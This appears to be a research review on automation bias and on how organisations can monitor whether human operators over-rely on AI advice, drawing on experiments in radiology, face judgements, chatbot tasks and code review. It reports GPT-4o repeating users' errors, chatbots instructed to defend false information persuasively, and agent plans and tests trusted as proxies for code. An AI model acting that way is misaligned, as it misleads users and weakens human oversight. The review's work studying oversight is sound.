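If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the expert's first estimate equals the AI's, because the denominator is zero. A weight of 0.5 isn't in itself evidence of bias, since averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible.

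Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The AI's influence grew under a time limit. Time pressure left the answers from negative consultations further from the truth but didn't make such consultations more frequent, so a monitor that only counted overturned judgements would have missed the larger errors.

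The result also depends on which decision the researchers record. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors in training read breast scans alongside AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. When the estimate was wrong but the doctors chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. A clinic that compared the AI's estimates with its radiologists' gradings, but not with their management decisions, would underestimate their deference.

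There is less evidence on omission errors by professionals. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. Still, the fall is consistent with the omission errors of Lyell's students, and it suggests that trained readers also treat the absence of a mark as a sign that there is no cancer.

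### From people to a network and back to people

The systems in these experiments did not learn from people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) added this step by training a network on one group's answers and then showing the network's answers to another group.

In their first experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended the faces from sad and happy photographs in known proportions, so every group had a right answer, and exactly half the groups were more sad. The participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a bias of about three percentage points. Most of the bias came from the first quarter of the task, when they gave that answer 56.72% of the time.

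Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on the resulting 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It answered "more sad" 65.33% of the time, a bias of 15 points, compared with three points in the training data.

Glickman and Sharot attribute the effect to noise in the participants' answers. The participants were right only 63% of the time, so their answers to similar faces were often inconsistent. When the faces poorly predict the recorded answers, a network can predict more accurately by favouring the more common answer. They tested this explanation by training the same kind of network on other sets of labels.

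| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3% | 15% |
| Random labels with slightly more "more sad" | 50% | 3% | 50% |

With random labels, the network could learn only that "more sad" was slightly more common, so it gave that answer every time. This is the extreme case that Veprikov and colleagues describe.

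The table also gives values for g, the factor by which retraining multiplies the bias. The same three-point bias gives a g of 1 with nearly clean labels, about 5 with the participants' answers and about 17 with random labels, so g depends on the labels as well as the software. In the clinic, amplification would probably be worst on faint shadows, where radiologists disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. The clinic could measure that disagreement before retraining by having two readers separately assess the same sample of scans.

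Next, Glickman and Sharot recruited 50 new people, who first judged 150 groups of faces on their own. On average they had no bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged another 300 groups. For each one, they answered, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer 32.72% of the time. In a separate experiment, people who saw no other answer changed their own only 3.97% of the time.

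More importantly, among the answers participants gave before seeing the network's, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% to an average of 56.3%. It was 50.72% in the first block of the interaction and 61.44% in the last. Participants couldn't have copied the network's answers for those faces, because they had not yet seen them, so they had learned its bias from earlier faces.

This makes it harder for a clinic to find an independent reference. A second radiologist who reads the scan without the AI's marks meets the definition, but if she has worked with the same AI for months, she may have learned to read scans as it does. Her agreement would then look like confirmation. A radiologist from a hospital that doesn't use the AI would be a safer choice. A holdout has the same weakness if the radiologists who read it use the AI on all their other scans.

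### Is it the machine's answers or the machine's reputation?

People also influence each other, so Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. These people saw the first participants' answers to 100 groups of faces and then judged ten new groups. Unlike the network, they passed the bias on without amplifying it. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first participants' 53.08%.

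Another 50 people then saw this group's answers. Two more groups of 50 saw falsely labeled answers, so one group thought the network's answers came from a person and the other thought people's answers came from an AI.

| Whose answers participants saw | What the researchers told them | Answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
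| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

How often participants changed an answer depended mainly on whether the other answers were labeled as coming from an AI or from people. They deferred about as often to people labeled as an AI as to the real network. The bias they learned depended on both the label and the answers themselves, and it was greatest when a network gave the answers and participants knew it. Glickman and Sharot suggest that a network is easier to learn from because its answers, even when wrong, are more consistent than people's.

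Physicians may react to the label differently from the people judging faces. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Perhaps physicians are used to deferring to senior colleagues, whereas the people judging faces had no reason to think a stranger was better at the task.

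### How much of the loop the experiment closes

Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the network on the last group's answers, so their experiment covered only one turn of the loop, in which bias passed from people to a network and then to other people. It provides no direct evidence about whether a second network would be more biased than the first.

The retraining formula gives a rough estimate of how the bias would grow. The last group started with no bias and absorbed 6.4 points of the network's 15, or about 42%. If people absorb 42% of a network's bias and retraining multiplies what they absorb by five, each round roughly doubles the bias, and the second network would have a bias of about 32 points. This assumes that the second network would amplify bias as strongly as the first, and that its users would absorb the same share of a bias that was now much easier to notice. Both assumptions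 could be wrong. For example, people may stop listening to an AI that calls almost every crowd sad.

Glickman and Sharot's second experiment shows that people can also become more accurate by working with a system, and that they judge its influence on them poorly. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots in a cloud were moving to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and a biased one that overestimated by about 25 points. They always gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

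With the biased algorithm, participants' estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they used the accurate one. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm. Their bias averaged 5.0 points and grew by about one point per block.

Participants said afterwards that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two algorithms had shifted their estimates by equal amounts, relative to how much people's scores varied. A clinic therefore can't rely on asking its radiologists whether the AI has changed how they read scans.

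### The user's errors in the assistant's advice

A language model can pick up a user's mistake without retraining, because the conversation is part of its input. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, traced such mistakes from the user to the model and back to the user's final decision. In each of four imaginary survival situations, 60 participants with little chatbot experience ranked items alone, discussed the ranking with OpenAI's GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers compared every ranking with one by experts, which they withheld from GPT-4o.

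Their measure, error carryover, is the proportion of the user's wrong items that reappear in the assistant's advice:

error carryover = the user's wrong items that the assistant repeats / all the user's wrong items

A wrong item is one missing from the experts' list. If a participant's first ranking contains three wrong items and GPT-4o recommends two of them, the carryover is two thirds. Participants' first rankings contained 2.21 wrong items on average, and each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's advice.

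Koyuturk and colleagues scored rankings from 0 to 1 with a standard measure that gives more credit for getting the top places right. In their statistical model, advice that repeated all of a user's errors scored 0.39 lower than advice that repeated none, when both overlapped equally with the user's ranking overall. The user's final ranking scored 0.09 lower, a smaller effect that links the user's errors, through the advice, to the final decision.

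Measuring only agreement would have given the opposite impression. The proportion of items that appeared in both the user's ranking and the advice was strongly associated with better advice, because many of the shared items were right. The researchers could see the harm only by separating the wrong items from the rest. This requires an answer key, which someone using a chatbot for a real decision rarely has.

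Part of the carryover may have another explanation. Some items may look useful to almost everyone, including GPT-4o, so the model might have recommended them without any influence from the user. Koyuturk and colleagues didn't compare the advice with rankings that GPT-4o had made alone, although Lopez and colleagues made that kind of comparison with hospital cases. Koyuturk and colleagues also relied on the participants' own errors instead of assigning errors at random.

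Halfway through the experiment, all participants watched a video about AI and its tendency to agree with users. One group then learned general techniques for writing clear prompts. The other learned techniques for reducing sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

The second kind of training didn't reduce error carryover compared with the first. It did reduce a narrower kind of copying, in which GPT-4o gave a wrong item exactly the same rank as the user had. The odds of this fell to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. However, the group that received this training started with more similar rankings of wrong items, so some of the improvement may have been a return to normal. Final rankings did not improve significantly.

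Training has not fully protected physicians either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

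### Consistently wrong assistants, with and without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that whether people keep following a bad system depends on whether they learn the right answers. Psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. For the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

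In the first experiment, with 123 students, the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation. In the second, with 128 students, they didn't.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students who adopted its fifth answer, with feedback | Students who adopted its fifth answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
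| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. With feedback, students became more cautious about an assistant that had been wrong four times, though 61% of them still adopted its next answer. Some would have changed their answers by chance, because they felt unsure about the fifth question. Jones and colleagues put the chance level at about 40%.

A third experiment, with 420 students, removed this complication. On the last question, the assistant now contradicted a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence. Jones and colleagues also randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, so differences between groups of students could no longer explain the result. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer if the assistant had been reliable so far, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the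 figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant.

Feedback therefore helped people recognise a bad assistant, but not a bad answer from a good one. Students who had just seen the assistant proved right four times were especially likely to believe it when it was wrong. The first ten mammograms in Dratsch's experiment gave the AI a similar record of being right. A hospital's AI that is nearly always right also builds such a record, so its users may be especially likely to believe its occasional errors.

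In the third experiment, 42% of students adopted the assistant's wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% when it gave only a one-line hint with no argument. But feedback changed how students responded to hints as well as to conversations. This suggests that they learned whether the assistant was usually right, and didn't need to judge the quality of its arguments.

In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it just as often. They also resisted false claims better when they were confident in their own answer. In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, students in the first two experiments accepted its answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% when it was false. This difference disappeared on the fifth question,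 which they were unsure about.

Radiologists get more feedback on commission errors than on omission errors, because biopsies follow callbacks but not missed tumours. If they learn as the students did, they should become more careful when the AI marks something than when it marks nothing. Omission errors would then persist even if a clinic told its staff the result of every biopsy.

### Advice that reverses a bias

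An AI system can also push people away from a bias they already have. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) showed people photographs of strangers and asked them to choose two words from a list of six to describe each person's character. Earlier research had scored every word by how strongly people associate it with men or women. Without advice, participants tended to choose stereotypically male words for men and stereotypically female words for women.

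For a second set of photographs, the researchers highlighted two of the six words and presented them as an AI's recommendation. When the highlighted words matched the stereotype, participants' choices became more stereotyped than before. When the researchers swapped them, so that men received female-typed words and women male-typed ones, participants' original bias reversed. A second experiment with 191 people confirmed both results. The bias was also amplified and reversed in further experiments, in which GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions around the chosen words.

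Allan and colleagues conclude that people absorb reinforcing advice more readily than challenging advice. In the second experiment, participants' choices showed 46% of the bias in the reinforcing recommendations and 29% of the bias in the challenging ones. But these percentages describe participants' total bias, including what they had before the advice. A person who starts with a stereotype already leans towards the reinforcing recommendations and away from the challenging ones, so the percentages would differ even if both kinds of advice moved people equally far. At least part of the difference therefore comes from how the researchers calculated it.

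The experiment also cannot rule out that participants clicked on highlighted words without changing their impression of the person, because the recommended words were on screen while they chose. Glickman and Sharot avoided this problem by collecting each answer before showing the advice. They also tested a public image generator, Stable Diffusion. White men made up 85% of its pictures of financial managers. People who viewed these pictures became more likely to choose a White man as the probable financial manager in a new set of photographs, while people who viewed abstract patterns did not.

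A shift in radiologists' decisions after the clinic introduces the AI therefore isn't evidence of harm. If the radiologists used to call back too many patients and the AI recommends fewer callbacks, moving towards its recommendations could be an improvement.

### From the laboratory to a workplace

Most of the evidence for bias that grows with use comes from students and online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. People who have never judged the average mood of 12 faces have little reason to prefer their own answers. Radiologists have years of training, and the reader studies suggest that experience reduces deference, although their results conflict on whether it can eliminate deference. The professionals in those studies knew that their answers wouldn't affect a patient, which could have made them less careful than usual. Lyell and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the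 rate of automation bias in real clinics.

The rates of planted errors were also very high. Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions on 30% of the later mammograms, and some of Jones's students spoke to an assistant that was never right. Participants who notice frequent errors may grow suspicious, so the experiments could understate how readily people follow a system that rarely fails. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which highly accurate automation increased automation bias. The experiments could also overstate deference, because researchers often choose difficult cases or, as Jones and colleagues did, instruct the system to be persuasive, and ordinary errors may be easier to catch.

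Most of the experiments were also short. Glickman and Sharot saw bias grow over 300 judgements, and it was still high in the last block, so it's unclear where it would have settled. Field evidence on operators is needed to show what happens over a year, in which a radiologist might learn the AI's weaknesses from colleagues, stop checking altogether, or do both for different kinds of scan.

A clinic can use the experiments' methods more safely than their percentages. It could ask radiologists to record their own reading before the AI's marks appear, to measure how often they then change a right answer to a wrong one. The clinic would still have to wait for enough AI errors and identify which recommendations were wrong. If its AI is wrong on 2% of scans, it needs about 600 scans to see 12 wrong recommendations, the number that Dratsch and colleagues planted among 40 scans.

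## Behavioural signals in the logs of working operators

The clinic can collect some evidence about its radiologists without running an experiment, because its software already logs when a radiologist opened a scan, which images she looked at, what the AI recommended, what she decided and how long she took. These logs cover months of work on real patients, which the laboratory studies could not. But they don't show whether her decisions were correct, so almost every worrying pattern in them also has an innocent explanation.

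### Two operators with the same agreement rate

The agreement rate is the easiest signal to calculate, because it needs only the recommendations and the final decisions. A rise may mean radiologists have begun to defer to the AI. But the rate also rises when the vendor improves the AI, when the scans are easier, or when a software update makes overriding take more work.

Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 scans, and the AI is wrong about 50 of them. As before, each scan has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right one.

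| | Operator X | Operator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 950) | 950 | 915 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 50) | 10 | 45 |
| Agreement rate | 96% | 96% |
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| AI errors caught | 40 | 5 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 99% | 92% |

All 40 of X's overrides correct an error, whereas 35 of Y's 40 replace a right answer with a wrong one. The AI alone is right 95% of the time, so the clinic would make fewer mistakes if it ignored Y's overrides. A reviewer could not tell this from the agreement rate or the number of overrides.

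X and Y do differ in the share of wrong recommendations they accept, at 20% for X and 90% for Y. To calculate this share, the clinic needs an independent reference for a sample of scans, including those on which the radiologist and the AI agreed. A random sample of 100 of Y's scans would contain only about five AI errors, too few to judge one person, but the clinic can pool results across its radiologists or add seeded cases. Ibrahim and colleagues note that when people ask an AI about life choices or ethical judgements, there may be no clear benchmark for a right answer, in which case nobody can calculate the share.

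A high share doesn't prove that the operator copied. Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that catching an error depends on how detectable it is as well as on the overseer's ability. Some of the 45 errors that Y accepted may be tumours that hardly anyone could have seen.

People often make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, deepfake videos, hotel reviews and other material with and without AI advice. When the AI was wrong and one unaided person disagreed with it, a second unaided person gave the AI's wrong answer about 53% of the time. A clinic should therefore compare Y's 90% with the share of the same scans that radiologists misread without the AI.

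### Discrimination and response bias

X and Y differ mainly in discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad. Response bias is an operator's readiness to accept advice, whatever its quality. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives formulas for both discrimination and response bias.

Let H be the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Berger and colleagues call these the hit rate and the false alarm rate. (This kind of "false alarm" is a person's acceptance of bad advice, and has nothing to do with a monitor's false alarms.) The formulas are

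d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination and c measures response bias. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas assume that the operator forms an impression of how sound each recommendation is, and accepts the recommendation if that impression passes her cut-off. Her impressions of right and wrong recommendations form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres is d′, so an operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. The position of her cut-off is c, which is negative if she tends to accept advice and positive if she tends to reject it.

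X accepted every correct recommendation, so her H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to each count of acceptances and one case to each total. With this correction, X has a d′ of 4.10 and a c of −1.23, while Y has a d′ of 0.54 and a c of −1.51. Both accept advice readily, but X is far better at noticing when she shouldn't accept it. The value of 4.10 depends on the correction, so a small change in it means little.

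A strong tendency to accept advice can be justified. In Berger and colleagues' model, a neutral c works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and a negative c works better when the AI is more accurate. In their data on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%. Those people would have done better by accepting more advice, even without learning to tell good advice from bad.

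The clinic's d′ is calculated from final decisions, so it also partly measures skill at reading scans. Suppose a radiologist never looks at the AI's marks and reads 85% of scans correctly, whether or not the AI is right about them. She "accepts" 85% of right recommendations and 15% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 2.07 and a c of 0. Her d′ is higher than Y's, and she catches 85% of the AI's errors, while Y catches only 10%. Yet Y's decisions are more accurate overall, at 92% against 85%, because Y nearly always follows the AI when it is right, which is 95% of the time.

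The copying formula offers another way to use H and F. If an operator copies with probability a and otherwise reads correctly with probability q, then

H = a + (1 − a)q

F = a + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Adding the two gives H + F = 1 + a, so a = H + F − 1. By this estimate, X copies on 20% of scans and Y on 86%.

The estimate relies on the assumption that the operator is no worse on the scans the AI gets wrong, which is doubtful. Suppose a radiologist never copies the AI, but reads only 40% of those scans correctly and 87% of the others. Then F is 0.60 and H is 0.87, and the formula gives an adherence of 0.47 when it should be 0. The clinic can use the estimate to decide whose work to look at more closely, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone of copying.

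### When high agreement is reasonable

Operators who agree 96% of the time with an AI that is right 95% of the time may be competent, so the agreement rate alone is not evidence of automation bias. X, an excellent radiologist, has exactly that rate.

Knowing the AI's accuracy narrows the possibilities surprisingly little. An operator who accepts 960 recommendations, when only 950 are right, must have accepted at least 10 wrong ones, and she may have accepted all 50. In general, if A is the agreement rate and p is the AI's accuracy, the operator has accepted at least this share of the wrong recommendations:

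(A − p)/(1 − p)

For X and Y the minimum is 20%. The minimum is much more informative when agreement is far above accuracy. Suppose the AI is right about 90% of faint shadows and the radiologists agree with it on 99% of them. They must have accepted at least 90% of its errors, and no improvement in the AI can explain that. The clinic should therefore calculate agreement separately for each kind of scan and compare it with the AI's accuracy on that kind.

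The accuracy p in this calculation has to be measured against an independent reference. If the clinic measures it against its own reports, p equals A by definition, and the minimum is always zero.

### Changes of mind after advice

When radiologists record their own reading before seeing the AI's, the clinic can calculate a switching rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the radiologist adopts the AI's answer. The clinic should calculate this rate separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, because switching is desirable when the AI is right.

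Berger and colleagues calculated H and F this way, using only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. This excludes recommendations that the person would have matched anyway, so the results aren't comparable with those for X and Y. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. On average, people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they took too little of the AI's advice, given that it was right 77% of the time.

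This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people readily followed wrong advice. Part of the reason may be that people are reluctant to drop an answer they have already committed to. Also, about 70% of the unaided decisions came from non-medical tasks, such as classifying reviews and headlines. For four of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues had to estimate switching by comparing different groups of people, because nobody had answered the same case with and without advice.

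A low switching rate can also mislead the clinic if radiologists have absorbed the AI's habits, because they would then rarely need to switch. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment gradually learned a network's bias and began to show it in their first answers. Recording an answer first may also make a radiologist less deferential than she would be in the normal workflow.

### Time, source evidence, edits and reasons

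Raw decision time is hard to interpret because easy scans take less time. The clinic can instead divide the time a radiologist spent on a scan by the typical time for equally difficult scans read without the AI. It can rate difficulty by how often independent readers disagree about a scan.

How review time varies with difficulty reveals more than the average time does. Suppose a radiologist used to spend 60 seconds on an easy scan and 180 on a hard one. If the AI makes her faster, the times might fall to 40 and 120. If they fall to 40 and 45, she now spends almost no extra time on hard scans and may be copying the AI's answers, but the AI could also have pointed her straight to the spot that used to take her two minutes to find. Timers also keep running while she answers the phone. Extremely short times, like some that journalists have exposed in real systems, are stronger evidence of copying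 because nobody could have read the file that quickly.

A log can also show the share of decisions in which the operator opened the source evidence, such as the original images or a patient's notes, before deciding. A low share suggests that she relied on the AI's summary, although the main screen may have shown everything she needed. Even a high share is weak reassurance, because she may have opened the files without checking them.

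The monitor also has to distinguish source evidence from the AI's own account of its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses research on experienced software developers who supervised coding agents, AI systems that write and change code over many steps. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their logs could show that they opened the plan and the test results every time, even though they had barely looked at the code.

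When a system drafts text, the clinic can measure the share of words that changed between the draft and the signed version. If few words changed, the doctor may not have read the draft, or the draft may have been good. Heavy editing may only reflect her taste in wording, since she can rewrite every sentence of a discharge summary and still leave the wrong dose in it. The share of factual errors she removed is a more useful measure, but it again requires an independent reviewer to find the errors first.

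Some systems ask operators to give a reason when they override. An organisation can count how many of these reasons are specific enough for a reviewer to check against the case. A drift towards stock phrases such as "clinical judgement" suggests that overriding has become a formality, but the menu of reasons may also lack the right one. An override doesn't always mean that the operator thinks the AI is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the example of child-welfare workers, who may trust a risk score but decide against an investigation because there was one recently.

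Requiring reasons only for overrides makes accepting a recommendation quicker than overriding it, which by itself raises the agreement rate. The clinic could avoid this by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

### Action sequences and over-reliance on chatbots

Time, clicks and edits are plausible signs of over-reliance, but using them for monitoring requires evidence that they are associated with accepting errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for this association in the logs of 77 participants from two universities. The participants worked with a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give plausible false information and to defend it when challenged.

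In three tasks, participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's material for the article contained 11 planted errors, and its travel advice contained 20. For these two tasks, Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final answer. For the ranking, they measured how much worse participants did with the chatbot than without it.

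A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deletions and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds. They trained neural networks to compress the sequence of actions in each window into 64 numbers, and grouped windows with similar numbers into clusters. Of the 154 clusters, 54 passed two consistency tests, and in 18 of those, over-reliance was significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. The researchers read typical sequences from the clusters and described five patterns.

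| Pattern | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without edits | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first (article, trip) | Not found | Scrolled through the task page at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer once, then ranked the items alone |
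| Editing (article) | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Placed the cursor precisely and changed small parts |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused for a long time, then typed and deleted questions to the chatbot | Not found |

The last pattern, which covered only nine participants, suggests that slowness is not always a sign of care. These participants seem to have suspected that something was wrong, but they raised their doubts with the chatbot and its replies persuaded them. One wrote that they had discussed their reasons for disagreeing with it, "and it convinced me." A monitor that treated long pauses and follow-up questions as signs of independent checking would have classed these people as careful.

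Pasting is linked to over-reliance partly because of how over-reliance is measured. Someone who pastes a paragraph containing three planted errors and doesn't edit it will submit all three. Pasting would look much less harmful if the chatbot were usually right. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the 15-minute limit, the difficulty of the tasks, low motivation or ignorance of the subject could produce the same behaviour.

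The researchers set aside part of their data to test the clusters. They kept a cluster only if its over-reliance scores in the test data didn't differ significantly from those in the training data, and if the two averages were within 0.15 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. This removes many accidental patterns. But because the researchers used the test data to choose the clusters, the same data can't give an unbiased estimate of how well those clusters would predict over-reliance in new users. With 154 clusters, some will have passed by luck. Small clusters also pass the significance test easily, because a significant difference is hard to detect with only a few scores.

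Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model, but they suggest using the patterns as "soft" triggers for help, such as highlighting names and numbers in pasted text. That seems reasonable, because an unnecessary highlight does little harm. An employer would need much better evidence to discipline people for copying and pasting.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty risk score

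De-Arteaga and colleagues used a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study what professionals do with wrong scores in real cases. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from records such as past welfare involvement and criminal history. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

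The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score a worker saw with the score the tool should have shown. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some errors were large enough to change whether the supervisor rule applied.

Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging evidence that professionals don't simply follow the system's recommendations. However, these workers had heard the call and could check the administrative records themselves, so they had information that the fault hadn't affected. A radiologist who sees only the scan and the AI's mark has less information with which to spot an error.

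The study doesn't establish that the workers noticed the errors. Two calls might both display a score of 19 when the correct scores are 19 and 12. A worker who ignored the tool and judged each case from the call and the family's records would probably investigate the first more often than the second, and her decisions would look like skilled correction of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screening decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so the workers weren't ignoring it altogether. But it is unclear how much weight they gave to any particular score.

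Two other limits come from the fault itself. A false zero could change the score only for a family with something in its records, so the affected families may have differed from the others. The "correct" score is also only what the tool would have shown with the right inputs, so a worker who departed from a wrong score had not necessarily made the right decision about the child.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

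None of the signals so far shows whether operators are losing their skills, because the AI is always there when they decide. For that, someone has to test them without it. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple measure, the change in unaided performance per unit of time:

drift = [Q(t₂) − Q(t₁)]/(t₂ − t₁)

Here Q is the person's performance in a periodic check with the AI switched off. Di Santi and Florida tried the measure only in a simulation. In practice, each check needs to include many cases. If a radiologist finds 85% of tumours in January and 82% in July, her drift is −0.5 percentage points a month, but with 100 tumours in each check, chance alone could easily produce a difference of several points in either direction.

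The best-known field evidence on unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published an observational study of several hospitals in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Sánchez reports that the study's detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before doctors had routinely used AI to 22.4% afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a fall of "about 6%", which is the difference in percentage points and a relative fall of about a fifth.

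A hospital that tracked only its AI-assisted examinations could miss such a decline, because the assisted detection rate might be high even as doctors got worse at working alone. In two randomised trials that Sánchez also reviews, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%.

Sánchez classes the evidence of lost skill as a signal from a single study and notes that before-and-after comparisons are open to confounding. The rates in the two trials show how much detection can vary without AI. If the patients in the later period were younger or healthier, the rate would have fallen without any change in the doctors. Workload, staff or referral practices may also have changed. Even if the AI caused the fall, the detection rate doesn't show whether doctors have lost the ability to recognise an adenoma or have got used to waiting for a prompt. Doctors who have got used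 to prompts might recover within days of working without AI.

### Code review as AI output grows

Operators may check less because they have more to check, even if their opinion of the AI hasn't changed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the shared version.

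The company approached its target ten months later. By then, it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging.

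The increase in approvals without comment suggests that people were checking less. But bots wrote about half of all comments, so an automated reviewer may already have raised the points that a person would have made. The code may also have needed fewer comments. The stable rate of reversals fits these more favourable explanations but doesn't confirm them, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and less careful reviewers notice fewer problems. There were also about twice as many pull requests per engineer, so a stable rate means roughly twice as many reversals per engineer.

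The study by He and colleagues gives stronger evidence about output than about review. It compared each developer's number of pull requests before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much, so the researchers don't claim to know the exact size of the effect. The comparison also doesn't isolate what made reviewers comment less, because growing workload, trust in the automated reviewers and pressure to meet the target all began at about the same time.

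Many coding agents produce another kind of log, because they ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who see these requests repeatedly stop checking them closely. An agent's developer can easily calculate the approval rate by dividing approvals by requests. A careful user would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless, so a rate that high would not by itself show fatigue.

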